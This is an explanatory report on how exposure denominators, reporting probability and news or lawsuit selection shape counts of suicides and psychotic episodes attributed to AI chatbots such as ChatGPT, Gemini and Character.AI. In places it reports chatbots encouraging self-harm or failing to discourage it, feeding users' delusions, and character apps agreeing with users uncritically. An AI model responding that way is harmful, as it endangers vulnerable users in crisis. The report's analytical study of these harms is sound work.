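# Exposure denominators and the attribution of rare harms to specific AI products

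## Why the most used product collects the most harm reports

An exposure denominator measures how much people use a product. Investigators divide a count of harms by it to get a rate, such as crashes per million miles or deaths per million years of use. Without one, they cannot tell whether a product has many harm reports because it is dangerous or because many people use it. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades, because much of what they know about rare side effects comes from scattered reports by doctors and patients. The same problem now applies to AI chatbots, because families, journalists and lawyers have linked a number of suicides and psychotic episodes to long chatbot conversations.

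Most published accounts of harm concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) collected 71 news articles, and ChatGPT figured in 51 of them. There are also reports about other products. According to Futurism's *Harm Induction*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the student Luciana Ramos found accounts of mental-health harm for at least 27 chatbots in a search that ended in July 2025.

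In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT" and shared a post that blamed the chatbot for nine deaths. No independent investigation had verified the claims about the deaths, according to Pulse Nigeria's *'Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT,’ Elon Tells Users*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "almost a billion people use it" and that some of them may be in a fragile state, NDTV reported. Musk treated the count as a measure of danger and Altman pointed to the number of users, but the count alone is consistent with both readings.

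### Cases and reports

A case is one harmed person or harmful event, whether or not anyone reported it. A report is one account of a case, such as a news article, lawsuit, database entry or survey response. Many cases are never reported, and some are reported dozens of times.

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and wounded 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and bereaved families sued OpenAI over the shooter's earlier conversations with ChatGPT, filing seven suits in April and another 30 by September. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports more than 50 suits against the company over harm to users or bystanders, and 37 of them come from this shooting. The shooting adds 37 to a count of lawsuits, 35 to a count of people killed or wounded, and one to a count of events.

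Incident databases have the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on the press, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. That is between four and five reports per incident. For the 75 self-driving car incidents analysed in the paper, the average was between seven and eight.

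A single entry can also cover many cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is one entry in a news-based incident monitor, and it covers "dozens of cases". Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found both duplicates and composite entries like this one when they searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database gave them 12 matching entries for 2025, from which their software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these came from two composite entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's monitor gave 77 matching entries for the same year, but only three individual cases were left after they removed duplicates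 and composites.

### From cases to rates

Exposure (E) is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Investigators can count it in users, user-years, conversations, messages or hours. To calculate a rate, they divide the number of new cases in a period by the exposure in that period, which is the denominator. For example, 50 new cases in 10 million user-years is a rate of 5 per million user-years. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* distinguishes the incidence of new cases from prevalence, which is the share of people who have a condition during a period, whenever it began. A rate ratio is the rate for one product divided by the rate for another product, or for no use.

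The number of reports to expect for a product is then

> expected reports = E × (b + c) × q

The background rate, b, is the rate at which the product's users would suffer the harm if they did not use the product. The excess rate, c, is the additional rate of harm the product causes among them. People who ask whether a chatbot is dangerous are asking about c, which may be zero, or negative if the product prevents more harm than it causes. The reporting probability, q, is the chance that somebody notices a case, links it to the product and records it where investigators can see it.

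"Reports" in the identity means reported cases, so 37 lawsuits over one shooting count once. Otherwise the formula would need another factor for the number of separate accounts of each case. The term q is an average, and it is probably higher for cases that the product caused than for background cases among its users, because relatives are more likely to connect a death with a chatbot if they find months of despairing conversations on it than if the person used it for homework.

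Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both split raw incident counts this way, into the amount of use, the frequency of harm per unit of use and the propensity to report. Researchers lack values for these terms for chatbots, but they roughly know all three for Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic that was later linked to narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in young people. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, built a formal model of this kind for drugs, in which q is called "reporting coverage", and applied it to Pandemrix.

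In Finland 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 received the vaccine. By mid-August 2010 the authorities had one report of narcolepsy in that group, while an epidemiological study found 46 cases. So E was 688,566, b + c was about 67 per million, and q was 1 in 46, or some 2 per cent. Sweden had six reports for about 1.6 million vaccinated young people, and a study there found a rate of 126 per million, which puts q near 3 per cent. Anyone who divided reports by exposure would have understated the risk more than thirtyfold in Sweden and 46-fold in Finland. They would also have put the Swedish rate at 2.6 times the Finnish one, when the studies put it at 1.9 times. (With one report on one side and six on the other, that last discrepancy could easily be chance.)

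Caster and colleagues explain that reports divided by exposure are still useful as a lower limit on the rate of harm, because q cannot exceed 1. This requires removing duplicate reports first. The limit applies to b + c, though, and does not show how much of that sum is c.

### Comparing two products

For two products, A and B, the identity gives

> reports on A / reports on B = (E_A / E_B) × ((b_A + c_A) / (b_B + c_B)) × (q_A / q_B)

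The ratio of reports is thus the product of an exposure ratio, a harm-rate ratio and a reporting ratio. Suppose that A has 80 per cent of all use and 80 of 100 reports. The report ratio is 4 and the exposure ratio is 4, so the other two ratios must multiply to 1. If people report cases on both products equally often, the harm rates are equal. If a case on A is twice as likely to end up as a report, A's true rate is half of B's. With invented but consistent numbers:

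| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, in user-years | 80 million | 20 million |
| Reports | 80 | 20 |
| Reports per million user-years | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting probability | 20% | 10% |
| Cases | 400 | 200 |
| Cases per million user-years | 5 | 10 |

Even the bottom row does not show which product causes more harm. If the background rate is 4 for both, A causes 1 additional case per million user-years and B causes 6. But B might be a companion app whose users are lonelier and more often ill, and their background rate might be 9.5. B would then cause 0.5 additional cases, half as many as A, even though its users come to harm twice as often.

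The answer is just as sensitive to the exposure ratio. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80 per cent to around 60 per cent over 2024 and 2025. If A had 60 per cent of use instead of 80, with the same 100 reports, it would have 2.7 times as many reports per unit of use as B.

Nobody has measured whether q differs twofold between chatbots, but drug researchers expect differences of this kind. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* compares drugs for multiple sclerosis, one of which, natalizumab, became notorious for a severe brain infection. The publicity probably made doctors more likely to report that infection in patients taking natalizumab. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells readers of its side-effect reports that publicity and time on the market both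 influence reporting. In its guidance for drug makers, the FDA still recommends calculating reports per patient exposed as a first step, but it wants any comparison of two such figures "viewed with extreme caution".

Comparing one kind of product with itself at two dates is somewhat safer, because whatever stays constant in q cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which users in the United States sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. That is an increase of two thirds, even though the share of conversations with such a response fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent.

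That illustrates well why the denominator matters, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots became safer. Mengesha and colleagues had no independent count of undesired responses. They took the share of such responses from OpenAI's published tests of its own models, assumed that it held for every chatbot, and multiplied it by the number of at-risk conversations. Dividing the result by the number of at-risk conversations therefore just gives OpenAI's share again. Their uncertainty model assigned a 59 per cent probability to use having risen while harm per conversation fell, and 32 per cent to no classifiable trend.

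### Incident counts and large companies

The same clustering appears well outside mental health. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They counted each harmful event and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident, so their incidents are close to what this report calls cases. To study whether companies had warned investors about such harms, they kept the 1,901 incidents that involved a company with suitable filings at the US securities regulator before and after the event. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 per cent of these.

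That figure has no denominator, and all five companies expose enormous numbers of people to AI, so it can't be used to rank them by danger. It also combines harms as different as a fatal crash and a misleading picture in a search result. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Allmendinger and colleagues caution that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss incidents the media don't cover and overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. The q in the identity therefore tends to rise with a company's size and fame. Exposure does too, so it is hard to say how much of the 76 per cent either one explains. Of the 3,828 incidents in the full collection that involved malicious use of AI, 1,706 list no company as the provider or deployer of the system, so they appear in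 no company's count.

### Two arguments from the same reports

Musk's reading and Altman's can both be turned into proper arguments. Call the first one the argument from counts:

1. Most reports of harm name product A.
2. People do not use A more than they use its rivals.
3. A case on A is no more likely to become a report than a case on another product.
4. So A's users come to harm at a higher rate.
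5. Without the product, A's users would be no more prone to harm than the users of its rivals.
6. So A causes more harm per unit of use, and is the most dangerous.

People who argue this way tend to state only the first line and the last. They assume without saying so that E, q and b are equal across products, and so attribute the whole difference in reports to c. Nobody who has seen the usage figures would assert line 2 about ChatGPT. A careful defender would replace line 2 with the claim that A's share of reports is larger than its share of use, which can be checked, but would still need lines 3 and 5.

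The argument from popularity runs the other way:

1. A has most of the users.
2. If harm rates and reporting probabilities were the same for all products, each would collect reports in proportion to its use.
3. A's share of reports is about the same as its share of use.
4. So A's users come to harm at the same rate as everyone else's.
5. So the reports show nothing about A.

Line 2 follows from the identity. Line 3 is an empirical claim that usually goes unstated. Having most of the users explains having most of the reports only if the share of users roughly matches the share of reports. Even when they match, line 4 requires q to be equal, and it was not equal in the worked example above. Concluding from there that A is no more dangerous than its rivals also requires assuming that b is equal.

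A more modest version of the argument is only that the count is compatible with equal danger. It doesn't assume that q or b is equal across the products, only that nobody knows their values. But neither version gives any reason to think that c is small. If two products each caused one additional case per million user-years, they would be equally dangerous, but one with a billion users would still cause a thousand cases a year.

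## Choosing what to count as exposure

Both arguments need a figure for each product's share of use, and that figure depends on the unit. Road-safety researchers mostly count miles driven, for autonomous vehicles as for ordinary ones. Chatbot researchers have no agreed unit. These are the main candidates:

| Denominator | Question that the rate answers |
|---|---|
| Registered users | How many of the people who ever signed up came to harm? |
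| Weekly or monthly users | How many cases are there for each current user? |
| User-years | How likely is a person to come to harm in a year of use? |
| Conversations | How often does a conversation lead to harm? |
| Messages | How much harm goes with a given volume of messages? |
| Hours | How much harm goes with a given amount of time spent? |
| At-risk conversations | When a user is already in crisis, how often does harm follow? |

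The number of registered users is the weakest denominator because it includes people who tried a chatbot once and never came back, and it keeps growing even when use does not. Counts of weekly or monthly users are better, but each covers only one week or month, while cases accumulate over time. User-years solve this by adding up the time each person uses the product. One person who uses a product for a year contributes one user-year, and 52 people who use it for a week each together contribute the same amount.

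When a product grows quickly, its latest user count can be much larger than the number of user-years over the past year. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that the mobile app of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million in August 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. That amounts to about 83 million user-years if the app gained the same number of users every month, or about 52 million if it grew by the same percentage every month. Dividing the year's cases by the latest count, 157 million, would understate the rate by a factor of about two or three.

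User-years also depend on the definition of a user. Over a year, someone who opens a chatbot one week in every four adds a quarter of a user-year to a total based on weekly counts, and a full user-year to a total based on monthly counts.

### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose that product A has many light users and product B has a few heavy ones:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
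| Weekly users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Messages per user per week | 10 | 200 |
| Messages per week | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Cases in a year | 100 | 20 |
| Cases per million users | 1 | 2 |
| Cases per billion messages | 1.9 | 0.19 |

Product B has twice product A's rate of harm per user, but A has ten times B's rate per message. Both calculations are correct, but they rank the products differently because they are based on different assumptions about how a person's risk grows with use. Someone who sends 200 messages a week counts as no more exposed than someone who sends ten if we divide by users, but as twenty times as exposed if we divide by messages.

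The truth is probably somewhere in between. In this example, A and B are equally dangerous if sending twenty times as many messages on the same product doubles a person's risk. A is worse if the risk more than doubles, and B is worse if it less than doubles. For suicide and psychosis, nobody seems to have measured this relationship well enough to settle the matter.

Averages can produce both rankings even when the products are identical. Suppose that 2 million of A's users send 200 messages a week and the other 98 million send about six, while all of B's users send 200. Suppose also that heavy users of either product are harmed at a rate of 2 per million a year, and light users at 0.98 per million. A then has 4 cases among its heavy users and 96 among its light users, and B has 20 cases. These totals match the table, even though a heavy user is equally safe on either product. Investigators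 who can compare A's heavy users with B's don't have to choose between the two denominators. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison, because companies rarely publish how use is spread across their users.

B's users may send so many messages because they are lonelier people who would write a lot to any chatbot. Or B's design may keep them talking, in which case the extra messages are part of how B causes harm, and dividing by messages hides that. A parent deciding whether a teenager should have the app needs the rate per user, whatever the reason for the heavy use, while an engineer checking how often replies go wrong needs the rate per message. User-years are the better default for comparing how dangerous products are to their users, with messages or hours reported next to them.

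At-risk conversations have a similar weakness as a denominator. They partly correct for differences between users, since a companion app with many users in distress has more at-risk conversations and so isn't penalised just for attracting those users. But if a chatbot feeds delusions, and so doubles both the number of at-risk conversations and the number of cases, the number of cases per at-risk conversation stays the same and the product looks no worse. This denominator therefore suits questions about how a chatbot handles an existing crisis, but not questions about whether it helped to cause the crisis.

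Messages can also differ in risk. OpenAI has written that it is strengthening its safeguards "so they remain reliable in long conversations", which implies that the risk per message can change as a conversation gets longer. Even if the failure rate per reply is constant, the rate per conversation can be much higher. If 1 per cent of replies go wrong independently, 63 per cent of conversations with 100 replies contain at least one bad reply.

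### What public usage figures measure

The published figures for 2026 come mostly from company statements and Sensor Tower, an analytics firm. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) and The News in Data collected them for the largest chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues cite the website Business of Apps for Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters.

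| Product | Users | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | weekly, autumn 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | monthly, May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Gemini | over 1 billion | monthly, August 2026 | Google |
| Gemini | 662 million | monthly, May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Claude | 245 million | monthly, May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Grok | 117 million | monthly, March 2026 | SpaceX |
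| Character.AI | 45 million | monthly, 2025 | Business of Apps |

The News in Data does not cover Microsoft's Copilot, and no comparable 2026 count for it seems to be public.

OpenAI counts weekly users of ChatGPT and Google counts monthly users of Gemini, so the companies' figures are not directly comparable, although they are almost equal. A monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly one, because it includes everyone who used the product in any week of the month. If half of Gemini's monthly users open it in a given week, ChatGPT has 2.4 times as many weekly users as Gemini.

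Companies also decide for themselves what counts as use. Google announced 900 million monthly Gemini users in May, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million for that month. SpaceX, which owns Grok, does not explain how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X. OpenAI called its 1.2 billion users "collective", so the figure may include people who use only its other products. Anthropic does not publish a total number of users.

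Sensor Tower applies one method to every app, which makes its figures better for comparisons, but they still depend on what the firm counts. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported the firm's count of app users in June, which was slightly below the firm's estimate of 1.1 billion for May. The higher figure presumably includes people who use only the website.

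Web visits measure how much people use a product rather than how many people use it. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) gives 5.3 billion visits to ChatGPT in June, 1.1 billion to Gemini and 968 million to Claude. These estimates leave out mobile apps, which probably understates Gemini's share of use, since many people reach it through their Android phones.

ChatGPT is 1.2 times as big as Gemini by the companies' statements, 1.7 times by Sensor Tower's monthly users and 4.8 times by web visits. This range is wide enough to change which product has the higher rate of reported cases. If, for illustration, ChatGPT had four times as many reported cases as Gemini, it would have 2.4 times Gemini's rate per monthly user but only 0.8 times its rate per web visit.

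Time spent gives yet another answer. OpenAI said in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, but four times the total time. If both figures are right, an average visit to the rival lasts about half as long again as a visit to ChatGPT. (OpenAI also put ChatGPT's time at four times that of all other AI apps combined, which would leave almost nothing for the apps below second place.)

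Exposure should also be measured in the same country as the cases. International Business Times reports that Gemini had 16.5 per cent of chatbot web visits in the United States in October and about 25 per cent worldwide this autumn. Claude had 14.8 per cent in the United States and 11.7 per cent worldwide. If the cases come from American lawsuits, using the worldwide share would make Gemini's rate look about a third lower than it is.

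Unlike these figures, surveys can show what people use a chatbot for. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35 per cent of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In another, from spring 2025, 52 per cent of US teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12 per cent did so specifically for emotional support. But survey answers depend on memory and honesty, and people may interpret "mental health support" very broadly.

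Surveys also show that some people use more than one product. Among US adults who had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, about 72 per cent had used ChatGPT, 47 per cent Gemini and 15 per cent a product from a healthcare provider. These shares total 134 per cent, so adding up each product's users overstates the number of people. A case in which the person used two chatbots could be attributed to either product, or both.

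Counts of app users mostly leave out business and developer access. OpenAI's developer service processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute in early 2026 (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some of that traffic comes from other companies' chatbots that run on OpenAI's models. If a user of one of these chatbots comes to harm, a journalist may link the case to ChatGPT even though ChatGPT's user count never included that person.

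In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of usage measure affects the industry-wide trend in incidents per unit of use. They combined ChatGPT's and Gemini's users, ChatGPT messages, tokens and business spending on developer access into one index. This usage index grew 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, while their index of incidents grew almost fourfold, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 20 per cent of their 2023 level. The figure was 11 per cent when they left ChatGPT's users out of the usage index and 25 per cent when they left out Gemini's.

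The choice of denominator changes the size of the fall but not its direction. In a narrower comparison, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only an eighth. The incident index is also a poor measure of harm, since it mixes news reports and lawsuits with banned accounts and removed content. Trout and colleagues point out that token counts exaggerate growth in use, because newer models use many more tokens working through a question before they answer. Use has grown so much that the ratio falls despite these problems, but comparisons between two products at the same date have no such margin for error.

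### Estimating at-risk conversations in the United States

Mengesha and colleagues used public figures like these to estimate the number of at-risk conversations, which no company publishes for the whole market. Their framework starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. In their case study of self-harm, the exposure is an at-risk conversation, and the harmful event is an at-risk conversation with an undesired response. Such an event does not necessarily lead to a case.

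The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then by expert judgement. If the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. The analyst then classifies the problem by the trends in exposure and harm per exposure. If exposure rises, the problem is "escalating" when harm per exposure also rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure falls, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it also falls.

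For self-harm, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Fill in the months between with straight lines.
2. Multiply by 18 per cent, the share of ChatGPT's users who live in the United States.
3. Divide by OpenAI's share of web visits to chatbots, which fell from about 75 to about 60 per cent. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. For December 2025 the result is 243 million.
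4. Multiply by 0.15 per cent, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
5. Add up the weeks, which gives about 4 million at-risk conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
6. Multiply by the share of undesired responses: 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

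The last step gives totals of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations. Harm per exposure fell about 45 per cent, so the category is "mitigating".

On these assumptions, the annual total was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but applying the same inputs month by month shows a fall from roughly 600,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 to 130,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

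Step 4 of the exposure estimate applies one percentage, published in October 2025, to every month since January 2024, so the estimated tripling of at-risk conversations reflects only a tripling of users. The method would miss any change in how readily people confide in chatbots. It also counts only one at-risk conversation per person per week, and includes only people with explicit signs of planning or intent, a narrower group than people who seek support. Both choices probably make the total too low. Step 3 assumes that a share of web visits equals a share of users, which could make the estimate too high or too low. Its result for December 2025 is 243 million users, about seven in ten US residents, including children. That figure is more plausible if it counts people who use several chatbots more than once.

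The estimate can't be used to compare products because steps 4 and 6 apply ChatGPT's percentages to every chatbot, which assumes that Gemini, Claude and Character.AI have the same rate of harm as ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues recognise that this may hide real differences, noting that Character.AI is popular with teenagers and that character platforms tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. Google had published no equivalent figures for Gemini by May 2026. As OpenAI's share of users fell, the extrapolated share of the estimate doubled from about 20 to about 40 per cent. If users of other chatbots were twice as likely to have at-risk conversations, the exposure figure for the end of 2025 should be 40 per cent higher.

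Step 6 has a more serious problem, because its failure rates come from deliberately hard tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company chose test conversations likely to produce undesired responses, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". On its test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the August version of GPT-5 failed in 23 per cent and the October version in 9 per cent, close to the 20 and 8 per cent in step 6. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning and reports two other sets of self-harm tests, on which the failure rate fell from 13 to 7 per cent and from 20 to 11 per cent.

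The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million could therefore be far too high. If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary at-risk conversations as in the tests, the numbers would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would still hold after this correction, as long as the tests overstate the failure rate by the same factor for every model.

It is uncertain whether they do, and the 60 per cent for the older model, GPT-4o, looks like the weakest input. OpenAI reported some results only as graphs or relative changes and published no figures for the models before GPT-4o, but step 6 uses 60 per cent from January 2024 onwards. A fall from 60 to 8 per cent is a reduction of 87 per cent, but when clinicians compared answers from the new GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found only 52 per cent fewer undesired answers. If the failure rate had dropped by 52 per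 cent in August 2025 and stayed there, the same arithmetic would give about 5 million harmful conversations in 2025, and harm per exposure would have fallen by about 30 per cent instead of 45.

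## How news coverage, lawsuits and report forms select cases

A good exposure figure helps only if the known cases are representative of those that occurred. Almost everything outsiders know about individual chatbot cases comes from journalists, lawyers and people who fill in report forms. The reporting probability, q, therefore depends on what these people notice and think is worth pursuing.

### Where a case can be lost

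Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and its entry in a public incident database. For example, a man might come to believe, over months of conversation with a chatbot, that he has a special mission, and lose his job over it. Before his case can enter the database, somebody has to notice that he is ill and suspect the chatbot. A record of the conversations has to survive, and somebody who has it must take it to a journalist, a lawyer or a database. The database's editors then have to come across the story and decide that it meets their definition of an incident.

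The last column of this table is an inference from how each stage works, since nobody has measured q stage by stage for different chatbots:

| Stage | How a case disappears | Does a famous brand gain reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The person lives alone, or the illness looks ordinary | Hardly |
| Linked to an AI product | Nobody reads the conversations | Yes, because people ask about the name they know |
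| Recorded | The person deletes the conversations, or the family can't unlock the phone | Only if its app keeps better records |
| Disclosed | The family wants privacy, or no lawyer takes the case | Yes, because the story interests more readers and the company can pay damages |
| Picked up by a database | No editor or contributor sees the story | Yes, because people search for the brand by name |
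| Judged in scope | Editors decide that the story describes a risk and not an event | Slightly, because its cases come with more detail |

Small differences in the chance of a case passing each stage multiply. Suppose that people link 60 per cent of cases on a famous chatbot to the product, but only 40 per cent of cases on an obscure one. If the chance of disclosure is 30 per cent for the famous chatbot and 20 per cent for the obscure one, and the chance of pick-up is 80 per cent and 60 per cent respectively, a case on the famous chatbot is three times as likely to reach the database.

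*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) notes that the media often call the condition "AI psychosis or ChatGPT psychosis". A family that has read the second phrase will easily make the connection if they find ChatGPT on a relative's phone, but may not if they find a companion app they have never heard of. Report forms miss cases that people don't link to a chatbot. The 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), for example, came from the Human Line Project's form, and the people who filled it in had already blamed a chatbot.

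Lawsuits also capture only some cases, because a lawyer needs a client, a legal theory and a defendant worth suing. Trout and colleagues warn that the number of suits reflects the legal market as much as the underlying harm.

A few people's reading habits strongly affect which cases incident databases pick up. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors sent in 84 per cent of all submissions to the AI Incident Database, and most contributors submit stories they happen to read. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles, but only within a rolling four-day window, so coverage of a trial can create a new entry for an old case. Decisions about scope are also uneven. Within the OECD monitor's single entry on chatbots and mental health, the software labelled one article a hazard because it documented no concrete harm, and another an incident because it mentioned suicides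 among teenagers.

All these stages favour sudden, dramatic harm to people in English-speaking countries. A death is far more likely to reach the databases than the lost job in the example above. A chatbot that mostly causes slow harm, such as dependence, will look safer in the databases than a rival linked to a few deaths, even if it hurts more people.

The results from a collection of incidents can depend almost entirely on where its compilers looked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and spontaneous failures, but in only 5 of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share of harmful failures therefore mostly reflects how many records of each kind the compilers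 found. In the registry's main subset, 24 per cent of records involved real harm, rising to 40 per cent when the compilers excluded the ten websites that had supplied the most records.

### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

Hudon's review in *JMIR Mental Health* covers news articles that connect a specific psychiatric crisis with chatbot use. The search used Google News in a private browser window and took the first 100 results for each query. The main query combined terms for AI chatbots with terms such as psychosis, suicide and delusion. ChatGPT and Character.AI were the only brands in it, and they appeared again in two of the five supplementary queries. Of 214 articles, 71 met the criteria, which included being in English or French and coming from a recognised news outlet. Two coders read each of these articles and matched it to a case, which gave 36 cases.

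ChatGPT was the platform in 51 articles and Character.AI in 10. Meta AI and Replika, a companion app, were each the platform in one, and eight articles did not clearly identify a platform. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. The abstract presents the 61 as cases, but there were only 36 cases in total, so they must be articles. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults.

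The evidence was thin by medical standards. Of the 61 articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony, seven on a legal complaint and only one on a police or medical document. More than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, and only four mentioned any alternative explanation. Coders recorded whether legal action was mentioned for 45 articles, and 42 of those referred to a lawsuit. Hudon suggests that litigation makes cases more visible because it gives journalists a narrative, named opponents and documents. If so, news reports and lawsuits are not independent sources.

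The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, probably because Google News favours recent stories. Shortly before that, in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, had sued OpenAI. The best-known Character.AI case, the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, had reached the courts in 2024. The same search a year earlier would probably have given Character.AI a much larger share.

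The review counts platforms by article, not by case. ChatGPT accounts for 51 of the 71 articles (72 per cent), but its share of the 36 cases could be much lower or higher. Assuming each case involved one platform, ChatGPT's share would be 16 cases (44 per cent) if each of the other 20 articles was about a different case. It would be 33 cases (92 per cent) if the other three named platforms had one case each and the unidentified platforms were all ChatGPT.

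Counting articles inflates the leading product's share of cases if its cases get more coverage than its rivals' cases. For example, if the leader has 20 cases with three articles each, and its rivals have ten cases between them with one article each, the leader has 67 per cent of the cases but 86 per cent of the articles. Cases involving a famous brand are likely to get more coverage, but they may not. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, whose deaths attract heavy coverage, so the articles could easily be about only two or three cases.

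The search terms probably also favoured the two named brands. Hudon's review names only four platforms, while a search that Futurism reported used generic terms such as "chatbot adverse events" and found 27 chatbots. That search also covered academic databases and a wider range of harms, so the choice of terms explains only part of the difference.

### A news-based database against mandatory records

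Nobody can check how well news coverage tracks chatbot harm, because no complete record of the harm exists. Self-driving cars allow such a check, since California makes companies that test them report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85 months, though these dates span only 74.)

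The database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Reporting delays do not seem to be the main reason for the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by two months, the correlation rose only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

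They also used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, which ranged from no known incidents to a persistently high level. The two sources agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

> (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Perfect agreement would give a value of 1. An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes found five in the state's records, and only two of them also appeared in the database.

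These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Even a database that picked up collisions at random would correlate only modestly with the state's records, because it would contain so few. If collisions averaged eight a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database caught a random tenth of them, the correlation would be about 0.5. The two sources also cover different events. The database includes Teslas under human supervision and some incidents outside California, while the state's rules cover minor bumps that journalists would be unlikely to report. A comparison limited to serious crashes might show a stronger correlation.

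Still, 0.123 is well below 0.5, and a rise or fall in the database's monthly count is a very weak indicator of the number of collisions. Databases of chatbot harm are probably worse because, unlike chatbot harm, a crash happens on a public street where everyone can see whose car it was. But the test compared months, not companies, so it doesn't show whether the database overrepresents or underrepresents any one company's crashes.

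The content of the news reports was more informative than their number. Abraham and colleagues could tell from reading the reports when the company Cruise expanded in California and when it left.

### Publicity and drug side effects

In drug safety, the notoriety effect is an increase in reports of a side effect after it becomes well known. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists media attention, regulatory warnings and active monitoring projects as causes. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor*, which covers antidepressants in young people, notes that people may report suicidality more readily than other harms because it is so striking.

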